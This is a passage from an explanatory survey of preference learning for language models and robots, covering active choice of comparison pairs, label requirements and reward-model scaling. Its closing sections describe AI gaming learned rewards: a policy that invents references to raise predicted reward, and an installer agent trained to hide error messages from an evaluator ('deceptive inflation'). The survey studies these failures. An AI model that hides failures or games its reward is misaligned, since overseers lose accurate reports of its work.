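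The variance is a simple substitute for expected information gain. It is 0 for the first two pairs in the table above, 0.16 for the third and 0.04 for the fourth, so both measures rank the pairs in the same order.

In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment about the water in vegetables as positive or negative. The most disputed pair of answers, "positive" and "Neutral.", gives the evaluator a real choice, unlike the least disputed pair, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

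The language model trains on many pairs that nobody judges. For each prompt, it uses the judged pair and the replies with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It then trains on the two best and two worst replies to each of 64 new prompts, for which no labels are collected.

### Keeping online training from collapsing

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse. Developers can go back to a saved copy or make smaller updates, but Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies gave worse results than their own. They added a small positive number, ε, to the training signal for each reply:

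signal for Y = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

A positive signal makes a reply more likely, and a negative one less likely. Each pair is used in both orders, so both replies get a signal. Suppose the reward model gives Y a 70% chance of beating Y′. Without ε, the signals are +0.20 for Y and −0.20 for Y′. Adding an ε of 0.05 changes them to +0.25 and −0.15, so training encourages the better reply more strongly than it discourages the worse one.

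The researchers showed that this "affirmative nudge" prevents the collapse, but did not show why. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), a study of a related training method, offers a possible reason. It found that models collapsed after training had lowered the probability of low-scoring replies too far. Making one reply less likely makes others more likely, and those are not necessarily good.

### A tenfold gain and a thousandfold projection

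With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. The win rate is how often the trained model's replies would beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. The tenfold reduction in labels comes from the whole method, including the fresh replies and the nudge as well as the choice of pairs. The periodic and online methods, which chose pairs at random, also did much better than offline training.

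Asghari and colleagues then projected a thousandfold saving, with a million labels doing the work of a billion offline ones. They fitted this curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

The curve passes through 50% when n equals a and approaches 100% as labels accumulate. b determines how quickly it does so, since multiplying the number of labels by ten divides the remaining distance to 100% by 10ᵇ. If b is larger for one method, that method's advantage keeps growing.

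The projection is sensitive to b. Going from 20,000 labels to a million is a 50-fold increase, while 200,000 to a billion is 5,000-fold. For the two curves to stay level, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method (ln 5,000 / ln 50). If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

A billion labels is also 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment, and the curve does not allow for either method levelling off below 100%. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, the thousandfold saving depends on the curve holding far beyond the data.

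The main limitation of both figures is that no people took part. The choices came from a simulator, a reward model built on the larger language model Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both replies, converts the scores to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and uses that probability to pick one at random. The random draw produces mistakes, but they follow the same formula that the new reward model uses to interpret the choices. The simulator doesn't model fatigue, confusion or skimming a long reply.

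The same simulator calculated the win rates, so a model that learned the simulator's quirks would score well. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the model it trains and makes correspondingly complex choices. But a simulator can make complex choices without reproducing the tiredness or inconsistency of human evaluators.

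### Skipping questions the reward models can answer

Asghari and colleagues ask for one judgement on every labelled prompt. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) skips the prompts on which an ensemble of reward models already agrees. Each model scores 20 replies, and the system requests a judgement if the top-scoring replies differ widely across models. If they are mostly the same, it uses the ensemble's label. It also discards pairs that the models, on average, rate as nearly even, with each reply having roughly a 29–71% chance of being preferred.

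The table compares this with online DPO on random pairs, using AlpacaEval win rates adjusted for reply length:

| Model | Labels, random pairs | Win rate | Labels, AERO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 64,000 | 12.9% | 31,500 | 15.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 38,400 | 40.5% | 18,300 | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 64,000 | 8.8% | 27,300 | 11.7% |

For the two Llama models, AERO performed only slightly better than SEA, an earlier method that also chose pairs with an ensemble. But it used 30–40% fewer labels than SEA for all three models. To check that the choice of prompts mattered, Singhal and colleagues randomly selected the same share of prompts for judgement. On average, random selection gave worse results at every number of labels they compared.

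Discarding comparisons between near-equal replies helped only slightly. However, the labels came from a reward model that always chose the higher-scoring reply, even when the difference was tiny. People would often choose almost at random in such cases, so discarding these comparisons might help more when people provide the labels.

### Good questions and good training examples

The most informative comparison isn't always the best one to train on. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models reply to each prompt and tested several ways of choosing two replies for a judge, which was also a language model. They then used the labelled pairs to train one model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in points out of 100:

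| How the pair was chosen | DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two replies that may be the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that may be the best, one that may be the worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a large model against a small one, with no judge (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

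With either of two new selection methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better DPO results than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full set without active selection.

DeltaQwen did best with DPO even though nobody judged the replies. As with OLMo 3, the larger model's reply was always labelled the better one, so the labels carried almost no information. DPO also learns from the text of the replies, so a clear contrast between them can be useful for training even when the winner is obvious. Expected information gain doesn't measure this benefit. But most of DeltaQwen's lead came from one benchmark, and its results dropped sharply with two other training algorithms.

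InfoMax did worse than random selection with DPO, although it resembles the rule that worked for Asghari and colleagues. One likely reason is that Asghari's team used the disputed pairs mainly to improve the reward model, and also trained the language model on its highest- and lowest-scoring replies. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DPO learned only from the disputed pairs. InfoMax was slightly better than random selection for training reward models, but the difference was just under the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues consider meaningful.

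### Pairs with no clear winner yet

An algorithm can also waste labels by measuring a difference more precisely than it needs to. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give priority to pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Their rule picks the pair with the highest value of

margin of error − size of the estimated difference in reward

Suppose the estimated difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 1 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but the difference is between 1 and 5, so it is clear which reply is better. The second difference is between −0.8 and 1.2, so either reply could be better. The rule gives −1 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second, so it selects the second to show the evaluator.

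Zhao and Jun calculated how many labels this can save when there are d pairs and a label for one gives no information about the others. The rewards differ by 1 in every pair except the last, where they differ by a small amount ε. The number of labels needed grows as d/ε² for a method that considers only the margin of error, and as d + 1/ε² for theirs. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

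Zhao and Jun also tested the rule on Anthropic's dataset of human choices between replies. The resulting reward models predicted new choices more accurately than those trained with five other selection methods, including random selection. The reward models were also better at picking the best of eight replies, according to two other reward models, though some of these differences could be due to chance. Zhao and Jun did not use the reward models to train a language model.

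Zhao and Jun's rule can keep selecting pairs of replies with nearly equal rewards, which AERO would discard. If two rewards differ by 0.1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose the better reply only 52.5% of the time, so each label carries about 0.002 bits of information. Zhao and Jun aim to rank every pair correctly, so it makes sense for them to keep collecting labels on such a pair. For a developer who only wants good replies, it hardly matters which of two nearly equal ones wins.

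### When random selection is as good

Choosing pairs by disagreement gave mixed results for Christiano and colleagues in 2017, and simple selection rules can still fail with modern language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The active method favoured prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, and then the pairs with the largest difference in reward implied by the model's own probabilities.

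Active selection had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random. In one test of harmlessness, with GPT-5 mini as the judge, a small Qwen model beat its starting version 85% of the time after training on random pairs and 66% of the time after training on actively selected ones. Each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random pairs.

Active selection did help prevent collapse in a fragile model. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection left it unchanged. In one collapsed run, the model gave only empty replies while its win rate rose above 70%, so a high win rate alone does not show that selection has worked.

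The researchers suggest that a modern model's replies are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. Their selection rule may also have been poor. It had no ensemble of reward models, so it measured the language model's uncertainty about what to write rather than uncertainty about what the evaluator prefers. It also chose among replies from a single model, while *ActiveUltraFeedback* used 30 models of very different sizes and could find much larger gaps in quality between replies.

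### What a question costs the evaluator

These language-model studies measure human effort mainly by the number of labels, but close comparisons can take people longer, as in Xing's experiment with tilted bars. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how people read replies as they compared them. Longer reading paths, and paths that looped back over the text, were associated with more disagreement between annotators. This suggests that disputed pairs can take more effort and still give less reliable labels.

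In another example of this problem from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt contained an article about a 1933 US order against hoarding gold and asked for the main reason behind the order. The least disputed replies were two nearly identical sentences. The most disputed were two multi-paragraph explanations that reached the same conclusion with different supporting arguments. A careful evaluator would have to check both explanations against the article.

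Suppose a pair like this offers 0.53 bits but takes 90 seconds to judge, while a simpler pair offers 0.30 bits and takes 30 seconds. The harder pair then supplies 0.35 bits per minute and the simpler one 0.60. Difficulty can also reduce the information gained per comparison. If the ensemble assumes that the evaluator is right 90% of the time, but the arguments are so hard to follow that the evaluator is right only 70% of the time, the gain falls from 0.53 to 0.12 bits. Bradley-Terry reward models can fail to account for this because they predict reliability from the difference in reward, whether or not that difference is easy to see.

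Bıyık and colleagues account for the evaluator's effort by subtracting a penalty from each question's expected information gain. The robot asks the question with the highest result and stops when even the best question's penalty exceeds its expected gain. They proved that this is the right time to stop under their model, because later answers can't be expected to add more than the best one available now. The penalty could depend on how long an answer takes or how hard the options are to interpret. Someone still has to decide how many bits of information are worth a minute of the evaluator's time.

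The same question can also be easy for one person and hard for another, so Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the evaluator along with the comparison. Most people might do little better than guess when comparing two long mathematical proofs, while a mathematician could quickly find the mistake in one of them.

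## How much feedback training has needed

Researchers have taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with 50 human comparisons, while Meta collected more than a million for a chatbot. Much of the difference comes from how broad the task is and how much the agent knew beforehand.

### From 50 comparisons to more than a million

Christiano and colleagues (2017) used 900 comparisons to teach Hopper a backflip. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) used 50 in *PEBBLE*. Before anyone gave feedback, their agent practised reaching as many different situations as it could, so even the first clips showed varied movement. The agent also kept its past experience and rescored it whenever the reward model changed, whereas the 2017 agents learned only from recent experience.

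In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, then adapted it to a new task with a few new comparisons. On simulated robot-arm tasks, this cut the feedback needed for the new task by a factor of 20. That reduction doesn't count the labels for the earlier tasks, so the method suits someone who wants to teach a robot many related skills.

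Language models have usually needed more feedback. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human choices to teach a writing style and 60,000 to teach summarising, but their summariser mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used about 65,000 comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and people preferred the resulting summaries to ones written by humans. With a similar number of labels, the second team used larger models and checked the evaluators' work much more closely.

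For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had people rank four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons.

Few developers have published human label sets that large since then. LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, released about 140,000 votes in 2025. The largest recent sets mix human and machine labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and trained their main reward models on 26 million of them. People helped label fewer than a million of the pairs, and models sorted the rest.

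| Source | Task | Labels | Human time, where known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnell and colleagues, 2017 | Bowling game | About 1,000 good-or-bad signals | 15 minutes | Six of nine agents beat their trainers |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated backflip | 900 comparisons | Under an hour | Reliable backflips |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | One Atari game | 5,500 comparisons | About 5 hours | Varied by game |
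| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Simulated backflip | 50 comparisons | Under an hour | A backflip |
| Luo and colleagues, 2024 | One robot-arm skill | 20–30 demonstrations, plus corrections | Usually 1–2.5 hours of supervised training | Success in all 100 trials |
| Abramson and colleagues, 2022 | Following requests in a simulated playhouse | 5.1 million marks | | 93% of the human success rate |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Writing style | 5,000 choices among four replies | | Text in the requested style |
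| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Summaries | 60,000 choices among four replies | | Mostly copied sentences |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | 65,000 comparisons | Thousands of hours | Preferred to human-written summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | General assistant | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | | Preferred to a model 100 times the size |
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | General assistant | 1.4 million comparisons | | The Llama 2 chat models |
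| Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | Reward model for general use | Under 1 million pairs with human help, about 25 million without | | Best open reward model on seven benchmarks |

These totals show how many labels developers collected, which may be more than they needed. The time spent on each label also varied greatly. The evaluators who taught the first backflip spent less than four seconds on each comparison. If "thousands of hours" means at least 2,000, each comparison of summaries took nearly two minutes. At one minute each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have taken about 23,300 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work for one person.

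### What more labels do for a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of labels raised their reward model's accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, ten times as many labels would add less than four points. Touvron and colleagues also saw accuracy rise with more labels, and it had not levelled off when they stopped.

Repeating such measurements with people is expensive, so researchers often use a large reward model as the evaluator. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the large model's choices.

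With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. With more, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training four times on the same labels did not change the results, but using four times as many labels improved them substantially, so the reward models lacked information rather than training time.

The figure of 2,000 is unlikely to be a general minimum. The robots in the table learned from fewer comparisons, but each had to learn only one simple movement. The simulated evaluator also never made a mistake, so a similar experiment with people might need more labels.

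### Few labels and over-optimisation

If a policy trains for too long against an imperfect reward model, its predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it starts sooner when the reward model has learned from few labels.

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from the original model by its KL divergence. This is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's replies, the same quantity that the penalty in RLHF limits. Their simplest way to move was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, this curve described the gain in true reward:

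gain = d × (α − β × d)

The coefficient α describes how fast the reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula has ln d inside the brackets instead of d.

Suppose α is 1, and more labels reduce β from 0.2 to 0.1:

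| Replies to choose from | Gain with few labels (β = 0.2) | Gain with more labels (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | 2.16 |

With few labels, the best result comes from searching about 1,400 replies, and searching more makes it worse. With more labels, the gain is still rising at 60,000 replies. The experiments showed this general pattern, as true reward rose and over-optimisation fell with more labels. However, α and β did not follow a simple rule as the number of labels changed, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how many to buy.

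### A limit that grows very slowly

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* how the number of labels and the distance from the original model jointly limit the gain. They assume that the rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that each reply has a probability p of suiting a given prompt.

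The argument has three steps:

1. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels reveal nothing about any other reply, so the policy can't do better than to pick the best of these.
2. The average value of the best of m draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. The best of a larger pool is better, but only slightly.
3. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K from the original model can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information.

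Together these give

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

If 1% of replies suit a given prompt, the limits are as follows:

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations | Divergence K at which labels become the tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.47 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.26 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.45 | 9.9 |

A thousand times as many labels raises the limit by 80%. The last column is a rough guide to how far to let the policy move. Stopping much earlier wastes some of the labels, and going much further risks over-optimisation.

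Aouad and colleagues then tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the evaluator. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each to choose among up to 8,192 replies, and recorded the highest true reward it reached. For the smallest reward model, curves based on √(log M) and log M explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. Curves based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%.

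The diminishing returns are therefore clear, although the smallest model's results don't show which of the first two curves fits better. The larger models' results fitted √(log M) significantly better. When the researchers changed a third of the labels at random, the results followed a similar curve but fitted it less closely.

Some of the improvement attributed to more labels could have come from more varied prompts. Every prompt in the experiment had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered a thousand.

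### More labels or more prompts

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on solutions to up to 11,000 mathematics questions, varying the number of questions and the number of solutions per question separately. For example, 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 solutions each both give 55,000 solutions. For the same total, using more questions consistently worked better. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so this result may not hold for matters of taste.

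Hou and colleagues trained the policy on more than 200,000 prompts, with the reward model held fixed. The predicted reward kept rising, while scores on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly and then barely changed. More data for the reward model continued to help. Asghari and colleagues cite this study as evidence that RLHF gains little even from much more preference data, but the levelling-off concerned the prompts for training the policy.

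*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly found that results became noticeably worse when the researchers raised the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50%. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of good prompts. Adding prompts without new judgements trains the policy further against the same reward model, including its mistakes.

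In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, even offline training kept improving up to 200,000 labels. Aouad and colleagues' limit does not apply to the online method's tenfold saving, because it assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards.

### When one label informs many replies

Fewer labels are needed when behaviours share features. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and people choose between behaviours according to the Bradley-Terry model, the error in the estimated weights falls roughly as √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons.

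Take a household robot whose owner cares about ten features, such as speed, noise and distance from the stove. Each comparison shows two behaviours that differ by one unit in a single feature, and 1,000 comparisons give 100 for each feature. If the choices are close to even, each answer contributes p(1 − p) = ¼ to the precision of the weight, where p is the probability of choosing one of the two behaviours. The typical error is

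1 / √(100 × ¼) = 0.2

or, in general, 2√(d/n). Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, so 4,000. An owner who cares about 40 features also needs 4,000 comparisons, just to keep the error at 0.2.

This result requires the features to be known in advance, whereas a neural network has to find its own. People's errors must also be independent and follow the formula, and their choices can't be too one-sided. If people choose one behaviour 99% of the time, p(1 − p) is only about 0.01, and an equally precise estimate takes 25 times as many labels as it would if choices were evenly split.

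The most important condition is that the labels cover the kinds of behaviour the trained policy will show. If only 10 of the 1,000 comparisons involve distance from the stove, the typical error for its weight rises to 0.63. If none do, the labels contain no information about that weight, and collecting a million more of the same kind would not help.

Training makes this worse because it pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model overvalues. For example, the owner might dislike the robot leaning over the stove, so that the true weight is −0.5, but the reward model might estimate it as +0.3. A robot that had rarely gone near the stove would then learn to lean over it.

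Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), as summarised by Aouad and colleagues, found that a policy trained on the plain estimate can fail even when the estimated weights converge on the true ones. A pessimistic method, which scores uncertain behaviour below its estimate, succeeds if the labels provide enough coverage. In the example, subtracting two typical errors from +0.3 gives about −1, so the robot would avoid the stove.

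An agent that can ask for new labels has another option. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe an online method that favours reward models under which the agent could do well. If such a model is wrong, the agent tries the behaviour, and the next labels can correct the mistake. After T comparisons, the agent's average shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

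exp(2r + r/β) × √(κd/T)

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here r limits the size of the weights, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and κ measures how different that model is from another policy that the method uses as a reference point.

The square root gives the same rate as before, but the first factor can be very large. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, it is about 163,000. For ten features and κ = 1, guaranteeing an average shortfall of 0.1 would then take about 26 trillion comparisons. The theorem is useful for showing how the requirement grows with the number of features, but not for planning how many comparisons to collect. Chen, Chi and colleagues also describe a newer variant that avoids the exponential factor, but its guarantee covers a simpler setting and the shortfall shrinks more slowly.

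### How far machines can stretch human labels

The Skywork researchers multiplied human labels in four steps:

1. Language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task and what a good reply would need. People corrected the notes for some pairs and judged which reply was better. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.
2. A reward model trained on the labels so far, and the researchers looked for pairs similar to those it got wrong.
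3. Language models labelled these pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples. The second and third steps ran eight times.
4. The best reward model, another one trained only on human-checked labels, and the language models sorted the remaining millions of pairs without human help.

The resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Some of these benchmarks use labels from other language models, so a high score could partly reflect agreement with those models. But on a benchmark of human votes, the new model predicted 77.3% correctly, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o.

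The number of pairs explains little of this. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the researchers' initial reward model. About 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model.

In a smaller test covering one round of labelling, human filtering raised the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, while language models working without human examples raised it by 0.1. Adding human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points more than they achieved without them.

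The information and tools people had when judging also mattered. In a separate test, feedback from people who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the score by 0.4 points. The improvement was 1.1 points when they also had the notes, and 3.2 points when they had the notes, search engines and other tools. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to pay for fewer labels and more checking.

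As in Cao's two-stage channel, machine labels can't add information about the goal beyond what the human labels and the labelling model already contain. If the model wrongly predicts that people like long replies, its labels will repeat that mistake, however many it produces.

Machine labels can still be very useful, because at the start of training the reward model has learned less than the models that label its data. The labels can pass on what those models have learned and apply it to millions of situations that no person has judged. This may explain why the largest improvement in Liu, Zeng and colleagues' project came in the last step, which involved no people but added the most data.

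The benefit should be smaller where models are worse at predicting what people want. In the researchers' tests, labels from language models alone matched human judgement 75% of the time on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. With human-labelled examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%.

### What sets the requirement

Prior training reduces the number of labels an agent needs, as the two backflips show. It can also reduce how much the agent gains from feedback. When Hou and colleagues trained policies of different sizes against the same reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a model with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

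Broader tasks need more labels because the model has more to learn about what people want. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human choices to teach a model one writing style, while Meta gathered over a million for an assistant meant to handle almost any request. Breadth doesn't fully explain the difference, though, since InstructGPT was also a general assistant and its developers used rankings for only 33,000 prompts.

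The cost of noise is easier to calculate. Suppose evaluators give the opposite of their intended answer with probability e. In the weighted-sum example, with choices close to even, the number of labels needed for the same precision grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)²:

| Answers reversed by mistake | Labels needed, compared with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 times as many |
| 16% | 2.2 times as many |
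| 30% | 6.3 times as many |

More labels can make up for random labeling mistakes, but not for kinds of behavior that the labels leave out. Touvron and colleagues found that a reward model quickly becomes less accurate when replies no longer resemble the ones it learned from, so they collected comparisons in weekly batches, using replies from the latest versions of their language model.

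## Why behaviour can miss the goal despite plentiful feedback

Suppose each evaluator picks the better of two replies 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of 11 evaluators will be right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Now suppose 60% of evaluators always pick the longer reply and the rest pick the better one. If the longer reply is worse, the majority of 11 randomly chosen evaluators will be wrong about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

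More labels cancel out random errors but reinforce errors that evaluators share. Other faults also remain however many labels are collected. The labels may fit more than one goal, or the reward model may be badly wrong about behaviour that rarely appears in them. Evaluators may miss something important, or reward whatever pleases them.

### Two goals that fit the same labels

A household robot's owner wants mugs on the low shelf. In the kitchen where the robot trains, the low shelf also happens to be the one nearest the door:

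| Kitchen | Options | Goal: the low shelf | Goal: the shelf nearest the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Low shelf by the door, high shelf by the window | Low shelf | Low shelf |
| New | Low shelf by the window, high shelf by the door | Low shelf | High shelf |

Every comparison from the training kitchen has the same answer under both goals, so it can't show which one the owner has in mind. If the two goals start out equally likely, they are still equally likely after a million labels. Which goal the reward model learns may depend on something irrelevant, such as whether the network can compute height more easily than distance.

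*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of this ambiguity remains with unlimited data. The paper groups all reward functions that would produce exactly the same feedback. A learning algorithm could learn any function in the group, which is harmless if they all lead to the same behaviour.

If people compare clips of every length and make mistakes at the rates the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, their answers determine the reward for every step that can happen in the training environment, but not for steps that can't happen there, such as reaching for a low shelf by the window.

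Demonstrations leave more open, because they show which actions a person chooses but not how much the person values each outcome. Suppose the robot's owner demonstrates carrying mugs quickly, although one in ten breaks. Two reward functions could explain this:

| | Mug arrives | Mug breaks | Average if 10% break | Average if 50% break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's true reward | +1 | −4 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
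| Alternative | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

In the owner's home, the two rewards lead to the same behaviour. On a slippery floor where half the mugs break, a robot with the alternative reward would still behave as it did at home. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if an action's outcomes have different probabilities in a new environment, demonstrations from the old one can't rule out any value for that action's average reward in the new one. In the mug example, comparing a clip of a broken mug with a clip of an intact one would reveal the difference between the two rewards.

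Ambiguity is often harmless when an agent stays in the environment where it learned. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of feedback then contain enough information to find the best policy. One exception is error-free comparisons, which give only the order of the options. Suppose an owner prefers getting a mug in one minute to getting it in three, and prefers waiting three minutes to having it broken. The robot can take a safe route that takes three minutes or a one-minute route that breaks 10% of mugs. The owner's comparisons are the same whether the two differences in value are 1 and 5 or 1 and 20. With 1 and 5, the fast route is better by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. With 1 and 20, it is worse by 1.1.

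If the owner sometimes made mistakes, how often they did so would show how large the difference in reward is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the owner would choose the broken mug over the three-minute wait about 0.7% of the time if the difference is 5, and almost never if it is 20. Imperfect answers can therefore reveal more than perfect ones, but only if people's mistakes follow the formula.

Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing ambiguity by collecting feedback in several environments. The robot would learn more about its owner's goal from one error-free comparison in a kitchen where the low shelf is by the window than from a million in the training kitchen.

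### Low average error and bad behaviour

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on labelled examples. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) explains why a low average doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Behaviour that is rare in the examples has little effect on the average, but training the agent can make that behaviour common.

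Suppose a reward model scores replies from 0 to 1. Ordinary replies deserve 0.8, and replies with invented references deserve 0. The reward model scores ordinary replies correctly but gives replies with invented references a 1. If one labelled reply in a thousand contains invented references, the model's average error on the labelled replies is only 0.001. A policy that maximises predicted reward will still invent references every time, because doing so raises its predicted reward from 0.8 to 1, even though its true reward falls to 0.

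A small enough average error does rule this out. Replies with invented references can only outscore ordinary ones if the reward model overrates them by at least 0.8, which adds 0.0008 to the average error, so any average error below that is safe. But for a fault that appears once in a million labelled replies, the limit is 0.0000008. A language model can go wrong in many ways, most of which rarely appear in the labelled replies, so a developer is unlikely to get the error low enough to exclude them all.

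The usual penalty for moving away from the original model can help. Suppose the original model invents references in 0.1% of its replies. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the best policy under the learned reward does so in 0.7% of replies, and with a β of 0.02, in 96%. A strong penalty limits the mistake, but also limits the improvements that training is meant to produce. Fluri and colleagues proved that even with penalties of this kind, low error in the learned reward can still lead to bad behaviour.

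Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves show a similar failure in practice. Fresh labels can help, as they did with the endless volleys in Pong, provided evaluators check whether the references exist.

### What the evaluator can't see

If evaluators see everything relevant and err as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, unlimited comparisons determine the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when evaluators see only part of the behaviour. Chatbot users, for example, may rate a reply without seeing the web pages the model read before writing it.

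In one example, an agent installs software by typing commands, and the evaluator sees only a log of the output. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the evaluator has to guess whether the installation failed and the agent hid the error, or the agent never tried to install it.

Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 5 and skipping the package is worth 0. A failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a hidden failure −3, because the user doesn't know there is something to fix. The table shows how the agent's options look to a trusting evaluator, who thinks a missing message means a hidden failure 20% of the time, and to a more suspicious one, who puts this at 50%:

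| What the agent does | True average value | Value to the trusting evaluator | Value to the suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 1 | 2.2 | 1.75 |
| Skips the package | 0 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

The trusting evaluator's feedback trains the agent to hide errors, and more labels from the same person make this result more certain. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors in this way deceptive inflation. An agent shows it if, compared with the best policy, its behaviour looks better to the evaluator and the evaluator overestimates it by more on average. The definition doesn't depend on whether the agent intends to deceive.

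An evaluator's suspicion can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation prints nothing unless the agent asks for a long log, which the user would rather not read. Suppose a silent success is worth 5 and a success with the log is worth 4. An evaluator who sees no message and thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent skipped the package will value the silent installation at only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so training produces an agent that always prints the log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

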